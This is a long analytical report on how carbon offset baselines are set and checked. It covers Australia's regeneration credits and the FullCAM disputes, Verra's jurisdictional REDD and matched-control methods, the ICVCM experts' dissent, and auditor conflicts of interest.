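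Almost half of the 3.4 million credited hectares had woody cover when the projects began. By 2022, forest had expanded by 3.6% of the credited area and sparse woody cover had shrunk by 2.8%, so total woody cover had risen by only 0.8%. Woody cover declined or barely changed at 143 projects, which had received 22.9 million of the credits.

The researchers also examined a 3-kilometre strip of land around each project. Cover inside and outside the projects rose and fell together, both before and after registration. Registration had no significant effect on total woody cover, but it increased forest cover by about 0.5% a year. Over six years, that would explain most of the gain in forest, but the study shows that the gain was far too small for the number of credits.

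For their later study, Macintosh and colleagues used a different map, Woody Cover Fraction. It comes from a random forest trained on lidar and field plots, so they were using a learned model to check a process model. They divided the credited land of 116 older projects into 35,362 cells of 100 hectares and tested whether the cells met the rules as the team interpreted them.

| Test | Cells that passed |
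|---|---|
| At least 80% of the credited land had previously been cleared | 5% |
| Average canopy stayed below 20% before registration | 71% |
| Canopy was at least 7.5% in 2023, or had risen by at least 5 points | 55% |

Only 28% of cells passed both canopy tests. But the team did not test the third way of passing a regrowth check, which is to count young trees, so some of the 45% of cells that failed the last test may have complied with the rules. The missing test does not affect the finding on credited carbon. Of the 87 projects credited with at least 13.2 tonnes per hectare, only 27 had an average canopy of 20% or more in 2023, even with the old trees included.

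### The regulator's defence

The Clean Energy Regulator argues that credits follow performance because developers must remove land that fails to regenerate. By May 2024, they had removed about 5% of the credited area, and the regulator expects more removals. The 244 projects then earning credits had received 43.2 million, and the regulator forecasts a lifetime total of between 123 million and 170 million, depending mostly on how much more land is removed. Early growth in dry country is slow and hard to see in satellite images.

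This describes the legal timetable reasonably well, but it does not explain the gap in carbon. FullCAM already allows for slow early growth, and the credits issued so far represent growth that should have happened by now. A project can be on schedule for the final forest test and still have received too many credits.

The regulator concedes that FullCAM cannot accurately predict carbon at a given location, but says it is generally unbiased across a region. Like California's regional averages, the model can be right on average and still be wrong for the land that enters the scheme. According to Macintosh and colleagues, the curve assumes that land starts with little woody biomass. Land with many mature trees has less room for new ones, so the model can overstate its growth. The regulator replies that the calibration plots include environments like those of the projects. It also cites an analysis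 by the national science agency, CSIRO, which found that the number of credits issued matched FullCAM's forecasts. That match is evidence that the regulator applied the model consistently, but not that the trees grew.

The regulator adds that changed grazing can produce regrowth outside the credited areas, for which developers receive no credits. That regrowth could offset some over-crediting, but estimating how much would require measurements of that land.

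Several reviews support the regulator. A panel led by the former chief scientist Ian Chubb found the method sound in 2022, and the national auditor judged the scheme's administration effective or largely effective. A 2021 analysis by Beare and Chambers found significant gains in vegetation compared with business as usual. Critics at the Australian National University (ANU, 2025) point out, however, that the Chubb panel said it "did not review individual projects". Macintosh and colleagues say that neither the panel nor the auditor systematically analysed data on regrowth in the credited areas. Beare and Chambers did study the projects' effects, so their result supports the regulator more directly than the other two reviews do.

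### Disagreement over the maps

The most technical objection is that national maps miss young, sparse forest. Moore, O'Reilly-Nugent and colleagues argue this in *National-scale datasets systematically underestimate vegetation recovery in Australian carbon farming projects* (2025). They disclose that they earn money from administering and monitoring carbon farming projects. They compared the government's vegetation map with airborne lidar at 500 random plots on five project sites.

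| National map | Lidar: non-woody | Lidar: sparse | Lidar: forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-woody | 131 | 97 | 42 |
| Sparse | 4 | 22 | 55 |
| Forest | 6 | 14 | 129 |

The map was correct at 56.4% of the plots, although the regulator requires developers' own maps to be at least 85% accurate. The map identified only 22 of the 133 sparse plots. Woody Cover Fraction also missed most vegetation with less than 20% canopy cover.

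Cris Brack, a forestry academic who reviews the projects for the regulator, found similar errors using independent auditors' field measurements. His sixth review, *Gateway Regeneration Checks for Human Induced Regeneration projects* (Brack, 2026), reports that places mapped as non-woody had an average canopy of 12% to 14%, depending on the state, whereas the regulator usually assumes 2.5% for such land. Two national maps often disagreed about which cells passed, and he concludes that such maps can flag doubtful areas but cannot establish whether those areas are regenerating.

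There is strong evidence that national maps understate canopy, but not by enough to account for the missing forest. In the lidar comparison, the true number of forest plots was about 1.5 times the number on the map. In the earlier Macintosh study, 75 projects had credits for enough carbon to form forest, but the map showed forest on only 21% of their credited land. Multiplying that share by 1.5 gives about 32%, when most of the land should have been forest.

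Underestimation also affects the starting point. Macintosh and colleagues argue that satellite errors should matter least at the canopy cover the projects should have reached by now. Brack finds that the bias shrinks once canopy exceeds about 30%. If a map misses 10 percentage points of canopy in thin woodland and none in denser forest, it exaggerates the growth from woodland to forest. It can hide growth in an area that remains sparse, but such an area should not have received as many credits as a forest.

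The map's errors may also have let ineligible land into the projects, because the original guidance allowed developers to use national maps to show that their land had no forest. In the lidar comparison, 42 of the 270 plots mapped as non-woody were forest. If the map was equally inaccurate before the projects began, about one hectare in six that it showed as non-woody was ineligible. Some developers have since found old forest on their credited land and removed those areas from their projects. An earlier review by Brack, published by the Clean Energy Regulator (2025), found that projects had lost an average of 6.2% of their credited area through better mapping and failed checks.

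### What the official reviews establish

Macintosh and colleagues could compare their results directly with Brack's first review (2023) because both used Woody Cover Fraction. Brack found that 85% of his sample points agreed with developers' maps and that most sampled projects had enough canopy to pass the first regrowth check. Macintosh and colleagues reply that he averaged canopy over whole projects, while the rules require every 100-hectare cell to pass. They say the results differ on existing forest mainly because he did not convert leaf cover into crown cover, which the legal definition uses. Critics at ANU (2024) also objected that the review published no figures for canopy over time.

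Brack's later reviews are more thorough, describing checks of individual cells and drawing on roughly 500 to 600 field transects, lines along which auditors measured canopy. The regulator picked many of the sites because maps suggested a problem there, so developers could not show auditors only their best land. Across 95 projects, Brack found that the checks give strong assurance and that forest cover is increasing.

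These reviews still leave important gaps. Brack examined projects that had already passed, so his sample cannot show how many failing projects would pass by mistake. His field comparisons measure existing canopy but not how much of it has grown since the project began. The data are confidential because they describe private land, so outside researchers cannot reanalyse them.

The checks can involve a lot of judgment. In one case, the regulator doubted that a project would pass its final test, which was a few years away. The developer's lidar showed that all the credited land would reach the required canopy if trees between 1.8 and 2 metres tall counted. The regulator accepted that these trees could grow another 20 centimetres in time, but warned the developer of the consequences if they did not.

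### Rainfall and comparison land

Even perfect maps could not show why canopy had grown. In Australia's dry rangelands, trees thicken in wet years and thin out in droughts. Average canopy on the credited land mostly fluctuated between 0 and 30% from 1990 to 2023, with peaks in wet periods. A briefing from Griffith University reports that almost 85% of Australia's mapped forest gain since the early 2000s was in existing native vegetation, mostly in rangelands. It suggests some of this gain may be greening after rain.

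The regulator accepts that rain triggers regrowth, but argues that young trees cannot become forest unless landholders control grazing and other pressures. It adds that developers bear the risk of drought without profiting from unusually wet years, because the credits reflect long-term climate. The claim about wet years is only partly true, since a wet year can help an area pass a canopy check and keep its credits.

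Macintosh and colleagues reply that decades of research have found that grazing has little lasting effect on tree cover in uncleared rangelands. Tree cover there has tended to increase since the mid-twentieth century, even with livestock present. Grazing can still suppress young trees locally for short periods, so some projects may have a real effect.

The best way to separate the effects of grazing from those of rain is to compare projects with nearby land that had the same weather. Moore and colleagues argue that the 3-kilometre strips the first study used were poor controls. The strips ranged from 4% to 926% of the size of the credited land and could include established forest or land where no forest could grow. Moore and colleagues also object that the study treated successive years as independent and had few observations of projects more than ten years old.

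The researchers had argued that the strips probably favoured the projects. Credited areas exclude land that cannot become forest, so the same rain should produce a larger proportional increase there than in a strip that includes such land. Moore and colleagues reply that the direction of the bias is unknown.

The later study answers several of these objections. Macintosh and colleagues restricted it to projects registered before 2017 and used a model that accounted for repeated measurements of the same cell. They paired each cell with one in the surrounding strip that had a similar canopy history back to 1990. Canopy grew significantly faster than on the paired land at 49 projects and significantly slower at 36, with no clear difference at the other 31. The average gain was positive but small.

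Pairing by canopy history partly accounts for soil and past grazing, since both affect how canopy responds to rain. It does not rule out differences in fire, water flow or later management. This uncertainty about the controls therefore matters more for judging individual projects than for judging whether the average effect is large.

### Whether the land must have been cleared

The largest apparent breach, the 95% of cells that failed the clearing test, is a breach only if the method legally requires the land to have been cleared. Macintosh and colleagues argue that it does. They cite the official explanatory statement for the original method, which says the method applies where "land has been cleared of native vegetation" and regrowth has been suppressed. They also argue that several eligibility rules make sense only on such land.

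The regulator and the environment department say that the method does not require land to have been cleared, only that grazing or another pressure has kept eligible land from becoming forest. Better satellite images cannot settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on which land people had cleared and still disagree about whether the rest is eligible.

If the researchers are right about the law, most of the credited land they studied was never eligible, even where trees are growing well. If the regulator is right, the land may be eligible, but FullCAM could still be the wrong model for it, because its growth curve is for nearly bare land and may not be accurate in existing woodland.

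### The November 2026 imagery

In November 2026 the Australian Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, released *Phantom Forests and the Safeguard Mechanism*, a report by eight researchers from universities and other organisations. It addresses the complaint about coarse maps. According to The Point, the researchers used better imagery to examine 50 projects and found that forest cover on credited land had risen by six percentage points. Cover on neighbouring land had risen by about half as much.

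Forest covered 37% of the credited land in 2025, although the number of credits issued implied full coverage. That share is close to the 32% obtained above by correcting the national map with the critics' lidar results, though the projects and years differ. Better imagery therefore seems to support the industry's claim that national maps understate forest, but also to confirm that far less forest has grown than the credits imply.

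If forest covers 37% of the land after a rise of six points, about 31% was already forest at the start of the comparison. The rules exclude existing forest, so either many areas should not have qualified or the researchers and developers classify forest differently.

Five researchers also each examined 3,000 11-hectare image squares. In 84% of cases they saw no change, a decline or only a slight increase. Including slight increases weakens the result a little, because early regrowth might look like that. The researchers have put the imagery online, so developers can challenge particular judgments.

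In *‘Invisible forests’*, the statement accompanying the release, the Australian Conservation Foundation calls the credits a "scam" and wants to ban coal and gas companies from using offsets to comply with climate law. The researchers allege serious maladministration. Their figures are evidence of over-crediting but do not establish that anyone acted dishonestly.

Brack's latest review came out five months before the report, so it does not address it. His criticism of national maps applies less to sharper images, but the disputes over comparison land and the legal meaning of eligibility remain.

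When the research appeared, a parliamentary inquiry was considering changes to the credit scheme, and participants already disagreed about them. The Queenslander's *‘Forests on the moon’* (2026) reported in late October that some critics thought the proposed reforms too weak, while others feared they would undermine confidence in the credits.

### A closed method that still earns credits

The method expired on 1 October 2023, when its ten-year legal term ended, and no new projects can register. Existing projects can earn credits for 25 years, in some cases until about 2050. By May 2024, 223 of them had not yet claimed their first credits. The Point reports that the method produced 40% of all Australian carbon credits last year and that its share is rising towards half.

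In early 2025 the government was developing a replacement that would also pay for regeneration. The oldest projects are nearing the deadline by which 90% of their credited land must be forest. The deadline can fall as early as 2028 for projects registered in 2013, and generally falls in 2030 for the large group registered in 2015. Unlike the earlier checks, this one requires forest-level canopy on plots of 0.2 hectares, so it will be much harder to pass with scattered old trees.

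## Baselines set by independent parties or measured afterwards

In Australia the government supplies the growth model, yet credits have still far exceeded actual tree growth, so a model can be wrong even when sellers don't control it. Registries are now trying deforestation baselines set by an outside party from past clearing across a whole province or country. An outside forecaster has less reason to exaggerate than a developer, but sellers can still enrol land where the forecast is too high. Under a separate reform, the registry waits until the period is over and counts credits against what happened on similar land without a project. This removes the forecast, but it makes a project's income hard to predict and requires land that is truly comparable.

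### A regional average shared out by a risk map

Under VM0048, Verra's replacement for its four older methods, the developer no longer picks a reference area or a forecasting model. Verra's *VMD0055 Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024) gives the detailed rules. Verra first defines a jurisdiction, which can be a country or a group of neighbouring provinces covering at least 2.5 million hectares. Its contractors examine satellite images of sample plots across the jurisdiction and record which plots lost forest over a reference period, usually ten years. Because the total comes from this sample, a classifier's false alarms do not inflate it. The average clearing per year, with no fitted trend or S-shaped curve, becomes the baseline for the next period, normally six years.

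Verra lowers the average slightly if the sample is imprecise. It makes no deduction if the margin of error at 90% confidence is 10% or less, and it rejects estimates with a margin above 20%. At exactly 20%, the deduction is 20% × 0.4307/1.6449, or 5.2%. The deduction covers sampling error in past clearing, but not the chance that future clearing will differ from the past.

A risk map then divides the total among the jurisdiction's forests. Verra's *VT0007 Unplanned Deforestation Allocation (UDef-A)* (2024) describes a simple benchmark model that sorts forest into 30 bands by distance from the forest edge, splits each band by district, and calculates the share of each piece that people cleared in the past. In its example region, 99.5% of the clearing occurred within about 2.2 kilometres of the edge. The contractors also fit at least two rival models, which can use roads and other features,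 to the first half of the reference period and test them on the second. A rival can replace the benchmark only if its median error is lower in both halves. Software then scales the map until the predicted clearing adds up to the jurisdiction's average, and a project's baseline is the sum of the predicted clearing in its pixels.

This test suits carbon credits better than the old score for overlapping pixels, because it compares hectares of clearing, which credits depend on, in grid cells about the size of a typical project. But the rules set no maximum error, and a median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. In Verra's example, the benchmark's median error on the data used to fit it was 316 hectares, in cells of about 95,000 hectares. That is about 0.3% of a cell's area, and tropical forests often lose only a few tenths of a percent a year.

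Developers also keep some influence over the result.

| Step | Who does it | What the developer can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Total past clearing | Verra's contractors | Nothing directly |
| Forest map | Verra's contractors | Can submit a local map, which replaces the official one if it is at least 5 percentage points more accurate |
| Risk map | Verra's contractors | Can submit data for the rival models |
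| Project boundary | Developer | Which forest to enrol |
| Carbon per hectare | Developer | Sample plots, equations and forest types |

The choice of forest matters most. Verra's *Activity Data Availability* (2026) offers free low-resolution risk maps that developers can use to judge whether a project is feasible. A developer can therefore search for forest with a high baseline before approaching its owners. Verra argued in a reply to CCQI that developers usually don't know the baseline in advance, and that regulations and talks with local people also determine where projects go. The free maps weaken the first point.

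In 2026 Verra chose Agresta, Space Intelligence, and a partnership of TerraCarbon and the Clark Center for Geospatial Analytics to make new maps. TerraCarbon staff had helped write the rules, and several Space Intelligence employees were among the critics of the 2023 study by West and colleagues. These connections are a reason to value the outside review that Verra requires before it releases final data, though they do not give the companies a stake in any one project.

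The work is also slow. By May 2026, final data were available for nine jurisdictions. The baselines for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso cover 2019 to 2024, but Verra released them in June 2025, after satellites had recorded the actual clearing for those years. A developer whose project was already running could check whether the forecast was favourable before deciding to use it.

### Joining when clearing is about to fall

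TREES, the ART programme's standard, applies a historical average to whole countries and large regions, and governments sell the credits. Cabiyo and Field (2025), in *Embracing imperfection*, describe its baseline as a five-year average and consider it a clear improvement on project baselines. Nobody has to draw a project boundary, and the region's total still includes clearing that moves between districts. But each government decides whether and when to join.

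Suppose two regions have each lost 100,000 hectares of forest a year. In one, a new government has begun to enforce forest law, and clearing will fall to 60,000 hectares a year with or without credits. In the other, a new highway will raise clearing to 140,000 hectares. The historical average gives the correct total for the two regions. But the first region can join and claim 40,000 hectares of avoided clearing a year without doing anything more. The second would have to prevent 40,000 hectares of clearing before it earned its first credit, so it stays out.

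Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity* compares clearing in 54 tropical countries from 2017 to 2022 with the average for 2007 to 2016, and shows how poorly such averages can predict later clearing. At the two extremes, clearing was 23% of the earlier average in Uganda and 213% in Cameroon. A Ugandan programme that achieved nothing could have claimed 77% of its baseline as avoided clearing, while Cameroon would have had to prevent more than half of its clearing to earn any credits. A five-year average might have been more or less accurate.

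A government can also leave TREES without penalty after one baseline period, even if clearing then rises again. Clearing rose again in 2021 and 2022 in Zambézia, a province of Mozambique with a World Bank programme, and wiped out all the reductions that the programme had counted. TREES requires governments to describe the measures they plan, but not to report whether they carried them out. A draft of version 3.0 calls for more detail, but according to Oeko-Institut's *Inputs to ART TREES 3.0 consultation*, a government could apparently still qualify with measures that were already under way.

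### The dissent of four experts

In November 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which awards a quality label to crediting methods, approved VM0048 and Verra's framework for regional programmes, as well as the standard version of TREES. Four of its current and former experts, Lambert Schneider, Juerg Fuessler, Quirin Oberpriller and Randall Spalding-Fecher, published the 54-country comparison as part of their dissent. Bloomberg's *Resignations at Carbon Oversight Body Raise Quality Questions* (2024) reported that Schneider and Fuessler also resigned from the expert panel in protest. Fuessler (2024) accepted that the methods were real improvements but feared they would supply the market with millions of labelled credits that were "non-additional, significantly over-credited, and of low permanence".

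The four also objected that VM0048 makes no deduction for errors in its risk map. A developer with local knowledge can enrol forest that is safer than the map implies. The rules also give developers some freedom to choose favourable estimates of carbon per hectare. None of the approved methods counts clearing that moves across a national border.

Verra replied that nobody has perfect foresight and that it updates each baseline every four to six years. It thought developers were unlikely to have much better data on deforestation risk than its own models, and argued that over-crediting in one area cancels out under-crediting in another. It also denied that clearing declines on its own, arguing that most places where clearing is falling already have REDD programmes or related efforts, and that clearing often rises again when these are undermined. It considered cross-border leakage impossible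 to address at the project level.

The cancellation argument fails for the same reason as in California, because land with too low a baseline tends not to be enrolled. A developer also needs better data than Verra only on one forest and the people around it, not on a whole province. Verra's point about why clearing falls is stronger, since a rule that treated every decline as natural would penalise governments that act early. But its main example, Brazil, also supports the dissenters, because clearing there has swung widely with politics and a historical average credits such swings to whichever projects happen to be enrolled. A registry can make a standard deduction for leakage across borders without monitoring another country.

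Verra said the dissenters were four of 26 experts and disagreed with an "overwhelming majority". ICVCM's *All perspectives round the table* confirms that there were 26 experts but reports no vote among them, and ICVCM's governing board made the decision. The silence of the other 22 is therefore only weak evidence that they agreed. ICVCM replied that it had considered the four experts' concerns and would monitor how the methods work in practice.

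### If clearing falls everywhere by half

The number of credits the invented 1,000-hectare project earns depends heavily on the kind of baseline. Suppose the risk map assigns it 20 hectares of clearing a year, based on the jurisdiction's past average. The price of beef then drops, and clearing falls by half everywhere. Without a project, the forest would now lose 10 hectares a year, as does well-matched land elsewhere. The carbon density and deductions are the same as before.

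| | Clearing in the project | Clearing truly avoided | Yearly credits, historical average | Yearly credits, matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project achieves nothing | 10 ha | 0 ha | 2,592 | 0 |
| Project prevents half the clearing | 5 ha | 5 ha | 3,888 | 1,296 |

Under the historical average, the project that achieves nothing earns two thirds as many credits as the one that works. A project can also earn too few credits this way. If clearing had been set to double to 40 hectares and the project had prevented half of it, the project would earn no credits under the historical average but 5,184 a year under matched controls.

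Updating the baseline helps, as Verra argues, but slowly. After six years, the new ten-year average combines four years at 20 hectares with six years at 10, which gives 14. The project that achieves nothing still earns 1,037 credits a year. The baseline reaches 10 hectares only after twelve years, and by then the project has sold about 21,800 credits that represent no benefit. A five-year average, as in TREES, would reach 10 hectares after one period.

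Large swings in forest loss are common enough to matter. Tropical primary forest loss fell by 36% in 2025, according to World Resources Institute figures quoted in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*.

### Comparison plots for planting and forestry

Verra already measures baselines afterwards in its methods for tree planting and forest management. Under its planting method, *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation*, crews use field plots to measure how much carbon the planted trees have gained. A satellite-based "stocking index" also tracks vegetation on the project's land and on matched control plots, which had a similar index in earlier years. If the index rises by 40 points in the project and by 6 on the controls, natural regrowth accounts for 15% of the increase, and the developer loses that share of the credits. Verra's *Overview of VM0047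 v1.1* (2025) reported 105 listed projects from 40 countries.

The developer can choose who supplies the index. Verra has vetted three companies, Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial, but projects can use others. Pachama's *Why are dynamic baselines necessary for high-quality reforestation credits?* reports that simple greenness indices can show growth on control land where there is hardly any, which wrongly removes 20% to 30% of a project's credits. These indices also stop rising once the canopy closes. The article recommends Pachama's own canopy height maps, and the company sells forest data and helps set up carbon projects, so it gains if developers believe the article. But the article also warns of the opposite error, where an index shows no growth on the controls and misses a real gain of 5%. A developer would profit from that error and has no reason to report it, and Pachama calls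 for someone else to check the data against measurements on the ground.

For forest management, VM0045 pairs each sample plot in a project with a weighted group of similar plots outside it. Verra takes the outside plots from a representative sample, such as a national forest inventory, and updates them over time. Suppose a project plot gains 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare in ten years. Its comparison group has one plot with a weight of 0.6, which gains 40 tonnes per hectare, and one with a weight of 0.4, which loses 50 to logging. The group gains 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 tonnes per hectare, so the owner can claim 26 tonnes per hectare before deductions.

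This removes the credits California issues on the first day, because the comparison plots start with about as much carbon as the project. It does not remove selective enrolment, because owners of plots with the same trees can have different plans. If this owner never intended to log, all 26 tonnes are excess, even though every measurement is correct.

### Pachama's test on forest without projects

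For avoided deforestation, Verra still relies on the historical average. Pachama has proposed matched controls instead and published a test of them. In *A description and initial validation of a dynamic baseline*, Golmant, Morrissey and colleagues pair each 100-metre pixel of a project with the most similar pixel within 100 kilometres. They judge similarity by slope, elevation, tree cover, plant growth, and distance to water, farmland, pasture and recent clearing. Each year's clearing on the matched pixels becomes the baseline for that year.

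To measure the method's error, the team drew 50 circles of forest around each of six Brazilian projects. Each circle was as large as the project but had no carbon project in it, and the team matched it to control pixels in the same way. Since nobody was paying to protect either the circle or its controls, both should have lost the same amount of forest. The method was largely unbiased, but its typical error was 49%.

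If the controls for the invented project lose 10 hectares in a year, an error of 49% is 4.9 hectares. A project that loses 5 hectares has therefore avoided 5 hectares of clearing, give or take 4.9. This baseline can show that a developer's forecast of 20 hectares is probably too high, but one year of data cannot show that the project prevented any clearing. Five years of data would reduce the error to about 22% if the errors were independent, but a lasting mismatch between the project and its controls would not average out. Golmant and colleagues similarly conclude that their baseline can detect large over-crediting but not yet small differences.

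They found two of the six projects consistently over-credited and one consistently under-credited. Two had baselines close to Pachama's, and results for the sixth varied from year to year. These findings are more favourable to developers than the synthesis of 44 projects by Swinfield and colleagues, but the team considers six projects too few for general conclusions. Some controls were also poor matches, which seemed to cause the largest errors.

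The team placed its circles at random, but developers choose their land. The test can therefore show that matching works for ordinary forest, but not that it works for forest enrolled because a developer knew it was safe from clearing.

Pachama was also building an automated system for validating baselines, so it would benefit if registries adopted the idea. But it published the method's poor matches and proposed a public set of test sites on which anyone could compare matched controls with risk maps. A registry would need to keep some sites secret, because companies could tune their models to the public ones.

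### Objections to crediting afterwards

Developers need money before they can show results. Jaffer, Dales and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Global, robust and comparable digital carbon assets* that it can take 5 to 10 years to verify a forest project's first benefit. Income also depends on how much forest is cleared elsewhere, which the developer cannot control. In the example above, the effective project earns 1,296 credits a year instead of 3,888, so it needs three times the price to cover the same costs.

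Buyers might be able to afford this. Jaffer and colleagues examine an African rainforest project whose credits cost £5.80 each. They estimate that only 23% of the credited benefit is additional and that, because it is temporary, it is worth 35% as much as permanent storage. A real, permanent tonne therefore costs about £73, compared with £900 from Climeworks, a company that removes carbon dioxide from the air. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* argues that if forest credits sold for prices closer to these, the financial pressure to inflate them would disappear. That seems too optimistic, because although a higher price would help honest projects survive, it would also make every false credit worth more.

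Control land can also run out, because every forest that joins a project is one fewer to compare with. A programme that covers an entire province leaves no untreated forest inside it, so analysts would have to use forests in other provinces or countries, which have different laws and markets. As regional programmes spread, they could therefore become harder to check by matching.

Projects can also change what happens on the control land. Suppose a project area and an equally large control area would each have lost 10 hectares of forest without the project. The project prevents 5 hectares of clearing on its own land, but 2 hectares of that clearing move to the control area. The project area loses 5 hectares and the control area loses 12, so the measured benefit is 7 hectares when the real one is 3. Spreading the controls over a large region reduces this error. Pachama's search area begins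 at the project's edge, while PACT leaves a 5-kilometre gap. Developers should not know in advance which pixels will serve as controls, because they gain from every hectare cleared there.

Chance events can also distort the comparison. A project earns credits by luck when a fire burns the controls but misses the project, and a fire inside the project can erase the results of good work. Fire caused 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, so this problem is not rare. Using many scattered controls helps, but one large fire can still ruin a small project's results.

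Hidden differences between projects and controls could become a bigger problem than in past evaluations, where researchers applied matching to projects whose developers had no reason to exploit it. Once matching determines payment, a developer can look for land that resembles threatened forest in every feature used for matching but is safe for some other reason. The accuracy of matched controls in research is therefore not a reliable guide to how they would perform as a crediting rule.

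### Rules that compliance buyers accept

ICVCM's label does not decide which credits companies can use to meet legal obligations. Its *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025) states that it does not judge the same or similar methods when they are used in compliance systems. As of late 2026, CORSIA accepts government-authorised TREES credits but few from larger stand-alone REDD+ projects, California still uses its regional averages, and Australia still uses FullCAM for existing regeneration projects. The main forest rules in these compliance markets therefore rely on averages and simulations, while Verra's experience with matched plots comes mostly from the voluntary market.

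### Repairing offsets or phasing them out

Some researchers doubt that better baselines can fix offsetting. In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) review the literature and conclude that many of the most popular project types have "intractable quality problems". They cite a 2024 analysis of studies covering nearly a billion tonnes of credits, which found that fewer than one credit in six represented a real reduction.

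Romm and colleagues also base their argument on earlier attempts to fix offsets. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme from the 2000s, had stricter oversight than any other offset scheme of its time, with several stages of review. A 2016 study for the European Commission still found that 85% of the projects it covered were unlikely to deliver real and correctly counted reductions, and only 2% were very likely to. Romm and colleagues would phase out most forest offsets and direct buyers towards durable removal of carbon dioxide and the few project types that work well, such as capturing gas from landfills. Companies could still pay for forest conservation as a contribution, without subtracting it from their own emissions.

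Most of this evidence concerns older rules, so it cannot show how VM0048 or VM0047 will perform. But the new rules share two of the old problems: sellers still choose what to enrol, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the forest without the project.

Cabiyo and Field accept that credits will always be uncertain and propose insuring against errors. A registry would at first issue only as many credits as a cautious estimate supports, and release more if later evidence justified them. It would also keep a reserve for over-crediting, like the one for fires, and use it to replace any credits that an improved method showed should not exist. Cabiyo's employer, Carbon Direct, benefits from a healthy offset market, as the paper discloses.

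Such a reserve would have to be very large to cover errors like past ones. In the example of falling clearing, the effective project sells 3,888 credits under the historical average, but matched controls support only 1,296, so the registry would have to hold back two thirds of the credits. Uncertainty deductions today are often 10% or less. Verra's whole reserve for fires and other losses holds a little over 70 million credits, and Kariba's excess of 15.2 million would use up more than a fifth of a reserve that size. Cabiyo and Field concede that insurance suits random errors and that registries must first remove any consistent bias. They also note that most registries earn a fee on each credit, which gives them a reason to avoid updates that would reduce the number of credits.

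The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* defends forest credits and says registries should measure baselines afterwards, but its author thinks a company should almost never use a tonne saved in a forest to cancel one emitted elsewhere. The University of Cambridge already calls its own purchases "carbon contributions". If a contribution turns out to be over-credited, the buyer has wasted money but has not gained permission to emit more. Finding enough buyers is difficult, because a refinery or an airline with a legal obligation gains nothing from a contribution that does not count towards it.

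## Auditors, registries and rating agencies

Even when a baseline rule is good, someone must check that the developer has followed it. Auditors do this before a registry issues credits, and since about 2020 rating agencies have sold buyers a second opinion afterwards. Auditors approved the over-credited projects described so far, partly because many of those projects followed the rules and partly because auditors depend on developers for their income. A randomised trial in India found that auditors report much more honestly when the firms they audit no longer choose and pay them. But that trial concerned pollution readings, which a second team could check by repeating them, and no one can check a baseline that way.

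### What an auditor checks

An auditor reads the project's documents, visits the site and tests a sample of the developer's data against the registry's rules. In a forest project, the auditor may remeasure some plots, confirm the boundary and repeat parts of the calculation.

A wrong baseline can pass all of these checks. In the invented 1,000-hectare project, the auditor can confirm that the reference area and the regression meet the method's limits and that the developer has correctly calculated a forecast of 20 hectares a year, even when the right figure is 10. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist quoted by the news outlet Drilled, says registries ask auditors whether a project meets the requirements, not whether the developer's claims make sense. Under weak rules, he says, an audit is "effectively window dressing".

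Auditors still have a lot of discretion because many requirements call for judgments about things like whether a reference area is similar enough to the project. Cynthia Giles, a former US environmental enforcement official, told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit.

The industry gives conflicting accounts of what an audit is for. Giles says registries and developers tell buyers they can rely on auditors to ensure that credits are real. But the auditors' trade association, IAVVB, says the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* says an auditor's job is to determine whether a project has credibly followed the rules. If a buyer's credit turns out to be worthless, the registry may therefore cite the audit in its defense, while the auditor answers that the project followed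 the rules.

### Who pays whom

Developers usually pick an auditor from the registry's approved list and pay the auditor's fee. An auditor that rejects many of a client's credits can expect to lose the client. Verra's fees rise with the number of credits, according to Mongabay, so the registry that supervises the auditors also earns less when they are strict.

In most markets, a buyer would object to getting less than the seller claimed. Trishant Dev of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi told Drilled that a customer would notice if a shopkeeper sold two kilograms of potatoes as five. But a company that buys offsets can use a credit with no climate benefit just as it would use a real one, and inflated claims make credits cheaper.

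Even honest auditors can be biased. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe experiments on self-serving bias, the unconscious tendency to read evidence in one's own favour. In one experiment, researchers told auditors to imagine working for one side of a sale, and the auditors tended to favour that side even though they had no money at stake. In another, financial auditors had to explain their reasoning to a panel, which made the bias worse. Registries may therefore gain little by asking for longer written justifications.

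Developers will also hire and pay their auditors in the carbon market that the United Nations is setting up under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. The UN's standards require auditors to look for threats to their impartiality, such as advising a developer or financing its projects. But Drilled reports that the standards don't address developers hiring and paying their auditors, and that the UN supervisory body didn't address it either when it replied to Drilled's questions.

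Isometric, a registry for carbon removal, chooses and pays the auditors itself, and buyers pay Isometric. This removes the developer's hold over the auditor. The arrangement works best with buyers who want real removals, and less well with a refinery that only needs enough credits to satisfy a regulator.

### Ninety-five projects that auditors passed

In the *Science* editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued that the market cannot rely on auditors to guarantee credits. In a longer report, they examined 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves that Verra or earlier research had already identified as seriously over-credited. The projects had gone through 305 audits, an average of about three each. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 21 of the 33 Verra-approved auditors still active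 in December 2024 (64%) had approved at least one of these projects.

Giles and Coglianese acknowledge that their sample cannot show how often auditors miss over-crediting, because they picked projects where it had already happened. They wanted to find out whether a few careless firms had approved all the bad projects, and found that this was not the case.

The 64% figure is less striking than it sounds because it counts any auditor that approved even one bad project. The 95 projects make up 3.8% of the 2,485 that Verra had registered, so an auditor that had worked on 27 projects chosen at random would have about a 65% chance of having worked on at least one of the 95. The figure is consistent with a widespread problem, but it cannot show that some auditors are worse than others or that the method of payment is to blame. Testing the effect of payment would require a comparison with auditors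 whom developers did not choose.

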